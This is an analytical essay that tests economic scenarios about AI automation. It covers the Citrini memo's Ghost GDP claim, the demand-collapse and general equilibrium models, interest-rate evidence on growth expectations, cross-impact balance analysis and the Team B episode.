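| New data centres | | +5 → +10 | −5 → −10 | |
| Left over | 0 | 0 → +2 | 0 | 0 → −2 |

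GDP, the sum of consumer spending, government purchases and new data centres, falls from 100 to 97. AI services don't count separately, because firms use them to make other things. Firms save 10 on wages, pay 5 of it to AI suppliers, lose 3 because their total sales fall, and keep 2. The government's tax receipts fall by 2, so it borrows 2, in effect from the firms. GDP falls because customers buy less. All the money is accounted for, and no output circulates outside the economy.

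The size of the fall depends on what happens to the extra 5 that AI suppliers earn.

| Use of the extra 5 | Consumer spending | New data centres | Government purchases | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers build more data centres | 67 | 10 | 20 | 97 |
| Suppliers' owners spend it on themselves | 72 | 5 | 20 | 97 |
| Suppliers keep it | 67 | 5 | 20 | 92 |
| Suppliers build more, and the government borrows 3 for households to spend | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

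If the suppliers keep the money, the firms that dismissed their staff end up 3 worse off. They save 10 on wages but pay 5 more for AI and lose 8 in sales. Each firm expected to gain because its own layoffs barely affect its own customers. This is the memo's best idea, and *The AI Layoff Trap* models the same mechanism. The firms may well respond by dismissing more people, so a second round of the loop is possible without violating any accounting identity.

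Something like Ghost GDP can exist briefly. GDP counts unsold goods as inventory investment, so it holds up until firms notice the buildup and cut production. But most of the work AI takes over in the memo is office work, which can't be stored as inventory.

If a country imports its chips and 4 of the 10 it spends on data centres goes to chipmakers in Taiwan, that 4 becomes Taiwanese income, and GDP at home falls by a further 4 unless exports rise. This fits the memo, in which the economies of Taiwan and Korea do very well.

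### A model in which demand collapses

About a month before the memo, the economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, worked out when lost wages could shrink an economy. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn and buy nothing, so the island sells only 200 items a day, however many the machines could produce.

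In his model, firms produce only what people will buy:

GDP = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average share of extra income that people spend)

Baseline consumption is what people buy regardless of their current income. In Imas's example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60 percent of income, average spending from each extra dollar is 62 cents, and a baseline of 38 gives a GDP of 100 (38 ÷ 0.38). Advanced AI cuts workers' share to 5 percent, which lowers the average to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise the baseline only to 40, because people eventually have enough of everything, so GDP falls to about 52.

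The memo's labour shares give a smaller fall in GDP. If labour's share drops from 56 percent to 46, average spending from each extra dollar of income drops from 59 cents to 52, which cuts GDP by 15 percent if baseline consumption stays the same. Baseline consumption would have to rise by 17 percent to keep GDP from falling.

The simple model assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. Normally, extra saving pushes interest rates down until companies borrow the money and spend it on equipment. Imas includes this in a second version of the model, but GDP still collapses if interest rates can't fall far enough. In the 5 percent example, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to over 50 percent to keep GDP at 100.

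Imas doubts that AI will make the economy shrink, because that would require near-total automation, owners who want nothing more, too few attractive investments and a passive government all at once. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen goes further and argues that rapid progress would create so many desirable new products that people would want to spend. This argument is convincing for owners, who have the money, but weaker for workers who have lost their income, so the outcome depends on how much the owners buy.

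Imas also describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation shrinks the economy by a slower route. Software replaces programmers, young people earn less and save less, and so the country can't replace its worn-out equipment. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. A scenario is inconsistent if both this route and a collapse in demand cause the same slump at the same time, because the first requires too little saving and the second requires too much.

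### The size of the data centre boom

Brian Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) is the clearest attack on Ghost GDP. Every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone, so if labour's share falls by 10 points, the owners' share rises by 10. Owners consume some of that and save the rest, and their savings finance investment. In the memo, cloud companies spend hundreds of billions on data centres, which Albrecht considers the opposite of a collapse in demand.

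He is right about the identity, but the data centres are too small to settle the argument. American GDP is about $32 trillion a year, so 10% of GDP is $3.2 trillion. If, as Imas assumes, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20, moving that much income from workers to owners reduces consumer spending by about $2.2 trillion.

In the memo, cloud companies spend 150 to 200 billion dollars a quarter on data centres, or 600 to 800 billion a year. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) put AI investment at 650 billion in February 2026, when the memo appeared. Data centre spending in the memo is therefore at most about 150 billion a year above that level, and the increase would replace only 7 percent of the lost consumer spending. A data centre boom this small can happen alongside a slump in consumer spending. For GDP to hold up, owners would have to spend or invest another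 2 trillion, which the memo does not include.

Albrecht also objects to the memo's claim that AI makes dozens of jobs obsolete for each one it creates. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as people at coding and 10 times as productive at care work. An AI that does one person-hour of care gives up 10 person-hours of coding, while a person gives up only one, so more gets done if people provide the care. This means people will still have useful work as long as AI capacity is limited, but their wages may fall, as Albrecht accepts. In the memo, incomes fall mainly because people move to worse-paid jobs.

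### Citadel Securities' reply

Four days after the memo, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Citadel Securities' response. The trading firm made the same accounting point as Albrecht, that demand cannot collapse while measured output rises. The objection applies to a passage about 2028 in which Citrini Research wrote that "the output is still there" but no longer reaches households. In the memo's recession, real GDP shrinks, so the objection does not apply.

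Citadel Securities then argued that higher productivity raises real income. If AI lowers a firm's costs, the firm either charges less or earns more. In the payment table's worst case, spending falls from 100 to 92. If prices also fall by 8 percent, customers can buy as much as before, and real GDP has not fallen. Josh Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, adds that people who keep their jobs will have money left over for holidays or home renovations, which create work in places with no obvious link to AI.

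Most of the money that middlemen lose in the memo goes to their customers. In big cities, for example, the commission paid to a home buyer's agent falls from as much as 3 percent of the price to under 1 percent. On a $500,000 house, an agent who used to charge 3 percent loses more than $10,000, but the buyer and seller gain the same amount between them. The consultancy Capital Economics argues that what hurts one industry need not hurt the whole economy, and that the crucial issue is the balance between total supply and total demand.

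The reply about computing costs is weaker. Citadel Securities expects that rapid automation would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. But in the memo, a $200-a-month AI agent does the work of the product manager, who costs $15,000 a month ($180,000 a year). The agent's price could rise 75-fold before her employer would save money by rehiring her. If the memo is right about what agents can do, shortages of chips and power would probably slow the layoffs long before the price did.

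Citadel Securities also points out that owners can reinvest, distribute or spend their profits, and that governments can tax those profits. It accepts that owners spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do. It concludes that a lasting slump needs faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, negligible investment and unlimited growth in computing. A slump of a year or two does not need all of these conditions. In the payment table, GDP falls by 8 percent after wages drop by less than a fifth.

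The firm had better evidence on timing. In February 2026, unemployment was 4.28 percent, job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier, and the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. These figures make layoffs on the memo's schedule less likely, but they are irrelevant to whether the memo is consistent.

### The best case for the memo

A defender of the memo can drop Ghost GDP and argue instead that income shifts to people who spend less of it. The slump then depends on prices adjusting slowly. If total spending falls by 8 percent and prices fall by only 3 percent, real output falls by about 5 percent. Many prices and wages adjust slowly because contracts fix them in advance and employers are reluctant to cut pay.

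Falling prices also don't reduce debts fixed in dollars. Suppose the product manager pays $3,000 a month on her mortgage. That was 20 percent of her old salary and is now 80 percent of what she earns as a driver. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed borrowers would keep roughly the same income. Defaults would make banks lend less, which would reduce investment just when the economy needed more of it.

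The Federal Reserve could respond by cutting interest rates. The economist MacDonell writes on Finviz that the United States is far from a liquidity trap, in which rates are so low that further cuts don't help, and that the Fed still has room to cut. Its main rate was about 3.6 percent in February 2026, but it cut rates by about five percentage points in response to each of the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007. So it could cushion an ordinary downturn, though it might run out of room in one as deep as the memo's. Fed governor Lisa Cook warned that the Fed might be unable to counter job losses caused by AI, according to MishTalk.

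The government could also replace the missing income. In the payment table, borrowing 3 and giving it to households restores GDP to 100. In the memo, Congress argues over such payments while tax receipts run 12 percent below forecast. But a government that borrows in its own currency can pay households first and decide on taxes later, as Washington did in the pandemic. The memo's scenario therefore depends on politicians staying deadlocked as unemployment passes 10 percent in an election year.

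There is some historical support too. During the early Industrial Revolution, British wages lagged far behind output, a period economic historians call the Engels' pause. Robert Allen, who named it, estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Lichtenberg reports that Paul Kedrosky and Robert Armstrong, two financial commentators, cited the pause in support of the memo.

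The pause shows that workers can miss out on the gains from new technology for two generations. Pay relative to output fell by about 23 percent over those 60 years, compared with 18 percent over four years in the memo. But Britain's output kept growing because factory owners invested much of their profit. The pause therefore supports the memo's account of wages but is evidence against its recession, unless AI's owners invest much less than Britain's factory owners did.

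### Which claims fail

Ghost GDP is the memo's only fatal contradiction, because output that remains in the national accounts has to be someone's spending and someone's income. Citrini Research could remove the contradiction by writing that owners saved most of their new income and that output fell as a result. Several other claims look impossible, but each needs only an added assumption to be consistent.

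| Claim in the memo | Status | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output is still there but does not circulate | Breaks an identity | None would help |
| The loop has no natural brake | Repairable | Prices, investment and government respond too little for two years |
| Productivity surges in a recession | Repairable | Output grew strongly before it fell |
| Losing 2 percent of white-collar jobs cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent | Repairable | People who keep their jobs also spend less, or those dismissed were big spenders |
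| The labour share falls by 10 points with 10.2 percent unemployment | Repairable | Most other workers take pay cuts |

If the same number of people want jobs, a rise in unemployment from 4.3 to 10.2 percent means about 6 percent fewer people in work. Over the 28 months from February 2026, employment would fall by 2.7 percent a year. Output would end lower than it began only if output per worker grew by less than about 2.8 percent a year, which is too slow to call a surge. If productivity grew faster than that, output in June 2028 would still be higher than when the memo came out, and the recession would have reversed only part of the earlier boom.

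The spending claim uses the memo's estimate that white-collar workers account for 75 percent of discretionary spending. If 2 percent of them lose their jobs and stop this spending completely, the total falls by 1.5 percent, which is at most half of the claimed drop. The rest can come from other effects in the memo, where professionals who still have jobs start saving in case they lose them too, and the people dismissed are among the higher earners.

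The memo's fall in the labour share requires its largest assumption. A fall of ten points of GDP is $3.2 trillion a year, and the rise in unemployment puts about 10 million people out of work. Even if they had all earned $180,000 a year, their lost pay would come to only $1.8 trillion. If GDP stayed the same size, the remaining 150 million workers would each have to lose more than $9,000 a year to account for the other $1.4 trillion. The memo does describe pay falling across the economy, but its only example is the product manager who now drives for Uber. Nurses, builders and civil servants would also have to lose income within two years, mostly without AI being able to do their jobs.

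## Jobs, wages and growth in one economic model

In its memo, Citrini Research set the figures for unemployment, pay and the labour share separately, so a tester had to work out what might connect them. A general equilibrium model calculates all three from one set of assumptions. Accounting identities only require the totals to match, but general equilibrium also requires that, at the scenario's prices, firms would choose to hire its workers and rent its machines, and workers and investors would choose to supply them.

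Suppose AI cuts the cost of producing almost everything and output rises by a third, but neither wages nor the return on capital changes. This scenario contradicts itself unless something stops firms from competing. The accounts can balance if the country has about 80 percent more capital to receive the extra income, but firms would still make an extra profit on every sale. Competing firms would cut prices, or bid for workers and machines, until that profit disappeared, so wages or returns would have to rise in terms of what they buy.

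### An economy made of tasks

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a general equilibrium model of the US economy up to 2030. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI and benefits when customers and investors expect AI to transform the economy. The team published its equations and the source of each input, and an online version lets anyone change the main inputs. Outside economists commented on a draft but did not endorse the results. They included Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate of AI's effect is very low.

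In the model, firms produce output by completing tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Firms assign each task to a worker or to capital (machines, software and buildings), whichever is cheaper. AI can help a worker do a task faster, or it can do the task alone, which moves the work from labour to capital.

Tasks complement one another. A firm can't make up for missing electricians by reviewing more contracts, for example. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so when one task becomes 10 percent cheaper than the others, firms use only about 5 percent more of it relative to them. This limits the gains from automation. If AI did, for free, a share x of the work people do now, and every displaced worker found other work, output would be at most 1/(1 − x)² times as large, even with plentiful capital. That is an increase of at most 23 percent if AI did 10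 percent of the work, and at most about a doubling if it did 30 percent.

Charles Jones, who helped develop the model, calls the remaining human tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he concludes that growth accelerates only once AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

### Dividing the gain between workers and owners

The model's central equation states that wages and the cost of capital must together absorb the whole productivity gain:

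s_L × Δln w + s_K × Δln r ≈ s_L × m × d × a

Here s_L and s_K are the shares of income that go to labour and capital, 0.6 and 0.4 before AI. Δln w and Δln r are roughly the percentage changes in the wage and in the rental rate, which is what firms pay each year to use capital. On the right, m is the share of work AI can affect, d is the share of that work firms do with AI, and a is the saving on each task. All changes are relative to an economy without AI.

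In the middle scenario, m is 0.30, d is 0.40 and a is 0.45, so the gain is 0.6 × 0.054, or about 3.2 percent. The rental rate rises by 4.6 percent, which takes 1.8 points of that gain. Dividing the remaining 1.4 points by labour's share of 0.6 gives a wage rise of about 2.4 percent, compared with 1.9 percent in the exact solution. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, workers would get the whole gain and the wage would rise by about 5.5 percent.

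The split therefore depends on how much capital investors supply when returns rise. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3 percent more capital when the rental rate rises 1 percent. They reran their most extreme scenario with values other than 3 percent.

| Extra capital for a 1% higher rental rate | GDP in 2030 | Average wage | Net return on capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
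| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% | 41.2% |
| 3% (baseline) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 7.5% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% | 49.1% |

GDP and wages are relative to the economy without AI. The assumptions about AI are the same in every row, yet the average wage ranges from 9 percent below its no-AI level to 30 percent above it.

### Moving to another occupation

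Korinek and colleagues divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. As AI takes over those tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers, while rising output increases the demand for electricians, drivers and cooks.

Displaced workers have to search for jobs, and searching outside their own group is less effective. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job change group, which implies that an hour of searching in the other group is 17 percent as effective as an hour in their own. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4 percent, on the assumption that changing groups gets harder when many people try at once.

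Pay also adjusts slowly. Each year, cognitive workers' wages move halfway to the level at which firms would employ all of them. The rest of the adjustment comes through layoffs, as the extreme scenario shows when wages adjust at different speeds.

| Share of the gap that pay closes each year | Cognitive wage in 2030 | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% (baseline) | −11.5% | 17.9% |
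| 25% | −2.9% | 21.7% |
| 10% | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The model's two groups of workers are crude. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced programmers might move to. But the model classifies registered nurses as cognitive workers, the group that shrinks.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, which all start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026.

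| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
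| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive unemployment | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Overall unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. They receive 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, which equals about 60 percent of the economy without AI. The owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output. Restoring cognitive workers' lost income would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

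The starting labour share of 60 percent is a conventional round figure. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that workers' share hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, already below the substantial scenario's figure for 2030. The Citrini memo started from 56 percent. A tester should therefore compare how far the share falls in each scenario rather than its level.

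Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, asking about AI's abilities and use rather than GDP. They ran each person's answers through the model, and the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher.

### Claims that cannot go together

Some forecasts combine falling average pay with ordinary returns for investors. If AI raises productivity, the central equation rules out this combination, because any gain that doesn't go to capital has to go to wages. A forecaster who expects lower average pay must also expect scarce capital and high returns. The equation assumes competition, so the forecaster could instead argue that a few AI suppliers will keep the gain by charging far more than their costs.

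Another common claim is that AI will do a large share of the work without reducing labour's share of income. At the extreme scenario's settings, this would require about two new human tasks for every three that AI automates, even with unlimited capital. In the United States, there were about as many new tasks as automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as many from 1987 to 2017. In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek find that full automation, the limiting case, reliably lowers the labour share, although wages may rise or fall.

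A third claim is that office workers will keep both their jobs and their pay while AI automates half of what they do. Every row in the wage adjustment table has either a large pay cut or mass unemployment. Optimists can avoid this result by arguing that AI will mostly help office workers, or that cheaper office work will raise demand much more than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. Some of Anthropic's reviewers doubted that exposed occupations will shrink at all.

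The model also conflicts with the memo's account of displaced professionals driving down pay everywhere else. In the extreme scenario, pay outside the cognitive occupations ends 34 percent higher, because a larger economy needs more physical work and few people manage to switch to it. That result depends on customers buying everything the economy can produce.

### Paying for the extra capital

Korinek and colleagues link the amount of capital to its return, but do not work out who saves the money to pay for it. Their published figures allow a rough check. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of output. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock must grow from about 3.7 times 2024's GDP in mid-2026 to about 6.1 times at the start of 2030, and replacing worn-out capital takes another 0.8. Total investment is then about 3.2 times 2024's GDP, which is about three-quarters of what the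 economy produces over the period (about 4.2 times 2024's GDP).

Investment would therefore take about three-quarters of US GDP, compared with about a quarter without AI. The paper allows for foreign finance, but foreigners would have to lend the US the equivalent of about half its GDP every year. Actual AI investment was 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026. In the substantial scenario, investment would take a little over a third of GDP.

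Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that no equation in their model ties the return on capital to economic growth. They plan to add one, and expect that it could raise the return substantially. As with IIASA's energy models, the missing link could change the conclusions. If savers provided much less capital, the extreme scenario would move towards the first row of the capital table, where the average wage ends 9 percent below its no-AI path instead of 10 percent above it. Even in that row, more than half of output has to be invested.

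### What the model leaves out

The team lists other omissions, each of which limits the scenarios the model can check:

- **Demand:** Lost wages never reduce spending enough to cause more layoffs, so the model cannot test the memo's slump. It also leaves out the extra spending from data centre construction.
- **Robots:** AI affects only cognitive tasks, which is why physical workers do so well. The team stops at 2030 largely for this reason.
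- **Computing:** Chips count as the same kind of capital as office buildings, so a scenario can pass even if it needs more chips or electricity than the world can supply.
- **Individual workers:** A programmer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage at once, which understates the cost of losing a job.

Reviewers also disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

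### Why estimates of growth differ so much

AI also speeds up research in the model, but only slightly. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than without AI. The share of GDP that goes to research follows the same rising path with or without AI, so AI raises the research budget only by the same percentage as it raises GDP. New ideas also become harder to find, and a bigger budget takes decades to have its full effect. Better research never improves AI itself, because the team sets AI's progress in advance. The team regards the 0.6 percent figure as a probable lower bound.

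*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes that feedback. Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the gap between their results comes from what each model includes. In the second model, progress in one field of research speeds up others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years, meaning that output heads towards infinity in a finite time.

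The result depends on how well AI researchers can work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard growth models, research speeds up by a constant proportion each time the number of researchers doubles, without limit. Real projects have steps that must wait for earlier ones. According to the article, a technological explosion is still probable, but these constraints could delay it.

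*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model, connects growth to AI investment. Spending on chips and research increases computing power, which automates more tasks and raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips. An imaginary planner chooses how much the world saves and invests. The model therefore includes saving decisions, which Anthropic's model lacks, but its labour market has only two settings. Displaced workers either all find new work or never work again.

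The model's default run has world output growing by 23 percent in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. That forecast assumes the planner invests the optimal amount in AI, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts at $25 trillion for 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Actual investment was nowhere near that, so the forecast no longer applies, even if the model is right. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that the world may be investing far too little, but it could equally mean that the model leaves out some real obstacles. Epoch AI warned that adding obstacles until the results look reasonable may only produce the answer the modellers want, which was also a weakness of the IIASA scenarios.

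Acemoglu's low estimate and Anthropic's model use the same basic equation, which adds up the cost savings on each task, weighted by the task's share of spending. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, puts the estimate at about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. Korinek and colleagues call their modest scenario only slightly higher, which is true of the total gain, but the gain arrives much sooner. At 0.1 points a year, the economy would need about 16 years to gain the 1.6 percent that the modest scenario reaches by 2030.

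Most of the difference between the low and high estimates comes from the inputs. The product m × d × a is 0.012 in the modest scenario and 0.24 in the extreme one, 20 times as large. A 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast, summarized in Cunningham (2025), falls between them, at 1.5 points of extra US productivity growth a year over ten years. Someone who disagrees with Acemoglu therefore needs evidence about how many tasks AI can do, how much firms use it or how much it saves.

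### Testing growth forecasts against interest rates

If investors expected explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already be higher. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Fear of human extinction would have the same effect, because savings would be useless. *AGI and the EMH* (2023) used this argument to conclude that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy soon.

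Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed the argument in a 2024 working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They start from a standard rule:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

The number θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent gives 16 percent. The net return on capital in Anthropic's extreme scenario is only 8.3 percent because the model doesn't tie the return to growth in this way.

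Thirty-year US government bonds that protect against inflation paid roughly 2.5 percent a year at the end of 2025, up from below zero in 2021. Investors were clearly not confident of 15 percent growth, but this test is much less informative about smaller probabilities. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that, long before the bond matures, either everyone becomes vastly richer or humanity dies out. The bond's payment is worth almost nothing to them in those cases, so they pay about 20 percent less for it. Over 30 years, that raises the yield by only about 0.7 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would raise it by 2.3 points. Government borrowing or changes in inflation risk could easily hide the smaller effect.

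Critics can also question whether investors have thought carefully about AI, since market prices can be wrong for years and few traders will hold a losing bet on interest rates that long. They can also object that average growth may not reach the people who save. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total pay is no higher than it would have been without AI, and cognitive workers face pay cuts and layoffs. Those workers would want to save more, which would push interest rates down while firms' demand for capital pushed them up.

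## Testing scenarios that have no equations

A tester can compare a growth forecast with interest rates because both are numbers, but many AI scenarios are mostly stories about what companies, governments and workers will do. A tester can still check a story in two ways: by using cross-impact balance to score how each part supports or undermines the others, and by having a red team look for what the author missed.

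### How cross-impact balance works

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published the method in 2006. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from the University of Stuttgart institute where he developed it, recommends it for topics that experts understand only in words and that have too many connections to weigh up mentally. Testers take four steps:

1. They list the factors that drive the story.
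2. They list the possible states of each factor.
3. They score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. The scores come from experts, stakeholders or published research.
4. They go through every combination of states and add up the scores that each state receives from the rest of the combination. They keep a combination only if no factor has another state with a higher total.

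A small example based on the Citrini memo has three factors with two states each: layoffs (many or few), consumer spending (weak or strong) and government payments to households (large or small). The example assumes cheap, capable AI, and all the scores are invented. Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

| | Many layoffs | Few layoffs | Weak spending | Strong spending | Large payments | Small payments |
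|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Many layoffs** | | | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Few layoffs** | | | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Weak spending** | +1 | −1 | | | 0 | 0 |
| **Strong spending** | −1 | +1 | | | 0 | 0 |
| **Large payments** | 0 | 0 | −3 | +3 | | |
| **Small payments** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

The memo combines many layoffs, weak spending and small payments. The layoffs give large payments a score of +2 and small payments −2, because unemployed voters put pressure on Congress. Weak spending adds nothing to either score. Large payments therefore score higher than small ones, so the memo's combination fails the consistency test. Only one of the eight combinations passes.

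| Layoffs | Spending | Payments | Where the scores push it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Weak | Small | Large payments |
| Many | Weak | Large | Strong spending |
| Many | Strong | Large | Few layoffs |
| Few | Strong | Large | Small payments |
| Few | Strong | Small | Nowhere (consistent) |
| Many | Strong | Small | Few layoffs, weak spending, large payments |
| Few | Weak | Large | Many layoffs, strong spending, small payments |
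| Few | Weak | Small | Many layoffs, strong spending |

The first five rows show how the memo's crisis would end under these scores. Congress responds to the layoffs with large payments, which revive spending. As sales improve, firms stop laying people off, and Congress then withdraws the payments.

Eight combinations are easy to check by hand. Thirteen factors with three states each produce about 1.6 million combinations, so testers use a computer program for larger scenarios.

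### The IPCC's emissions scenarios

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied the method to the scenarios the IPCC published in 2000. These follow four storylines about matters such as population, economic growth and technology, and climate researchers used them for years to project how much the planet would warm. The IPCC had presented the scenarios as equally plausible.

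Schweizer and Kriegler found that the storylines varied widely in consistency. In an earlier account of the work, in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer explains that some scenarios described trends that reinforce one another and could therefore last. Others were unstable, and so better described a transition than a long-term trend.

The published set also had too few carbon-intensive futures. Schweizer found that some carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent, including ones whose emissions might exceed anything the IPCC had discussed, and that they remained consistent when some of the scores changed. The consistency of the A1T scenarios, the IPCC's futures with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, depended more on the scores. These scenarios became substantially more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy.

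At the time, global emissions were tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered, which seemed to support the finding about carbon-intensive futures. Emissions have grown much more slowly since the early 2010s. The method had shown that the published scenarios left out some futures, but it could not show how likely those futures were.

Kemp-Benedict reviewed the study in *Telling better stories* (2012) and concluded that the method should be useful for writing the next round of climate scenarios.

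### Scores are also judgments

Cross-impact balance replaces one large judgment, whether a story holds together, with many small ones, any of which can be wrong. Suppose a tester of the Citrini example thinks Congress would stay deadlocked however many people lost their jobs, and so changes the effect of many layoffs on government payments from +2 and −2 to zero. Nothing then pushes payments away from small, so the memo's crisis scenario passes the consistency test, and so does the combination without a crisis.

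Changing a score by one point can change which combinations pass. If large payments raise spending by 2 points instead of 3, they exactly cancel the effect of the layoffs. The two states of spending then have equal totals, so a third combination passes, with many layoffs, weak spending and large payments. A tester should therefore move each score up and down a point, much as Keepin varied the costs in the IIASA energy model, and report which combinations still pass.

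The method's main advantage is that critics can see each judgment and dispute it separately. A defender of the memo who dislikes the result has to argue for changing a specific score, which is more useful than arguing about whether the whole story feels right.

*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) raises a different objection, that versions of the method without probabilities can underestimate risk, whereas risk assessments usually aim to err on the high side. Discarding a combination as inconsistent in effect gives it a probability of zero. If each of the seven combinations rejected in the first version of the example had a 3 percent chance, the tester would be ignoring a total chance of 21 percent.

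Combinations that fail the test can also exist for a while. The memo covers a little over two years, and Congress could easily take that long to act. The method is therefore better suited to scenarios about lasting conditions than to scenarios about crises. It also ignores amounts, so it cannot detect that the memo's fall in the labour share is too large for its unemployment rate.

### Team B

Cross-impact balance tests only the factors that someone has listed. A red team can point out missing factors, but its members have their own biases. In 1976 the CIA allowed outsiders to challenge its estimates of Soviet military power, and the outsiders made larger errors than the analysts they criticised.

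The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a competing estimate, but CIA director William Colby refused in 1975. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), President Ford then faced a strong challenge from the right wing of his party, and the next director, George Bush, agreed to the experiment. One team of outsiders studied Soviet air defences against low-flying aircraft, and another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic goals, and people usually mean its report when they refer to "Team B".

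The CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976) states that the organisers deliberately chose people for Team B who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the CIA did. Team B argued that CIA analysts relied too heavily on counting weapons and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The introduction to a reprint in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation.

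In a chapter of *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's history of its work on the Soviet Union, the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms "proved to be wrong". According to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, the team expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. A 1989 internal review found that the CIA's estimates had also substantially overstated the Soviet threat in every year from 1974 to 1986, so Team B had pushed the agency further toward an error it was already making.

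One of Team B's arguments broke the rules of probability. American analysts had found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound. Team B found this hard to understand, given how much Moscow had spent on the research, and suggested that such a system might already be in use. But failing to find a system must make its existence less likely if finding one would have made it more likely. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that the system existed, and a 50 percent chance that analysts would have spotted it if it did. Finding nothing lowered the chance that it existed to about 18 percent (0.15 ÷ 0.85).

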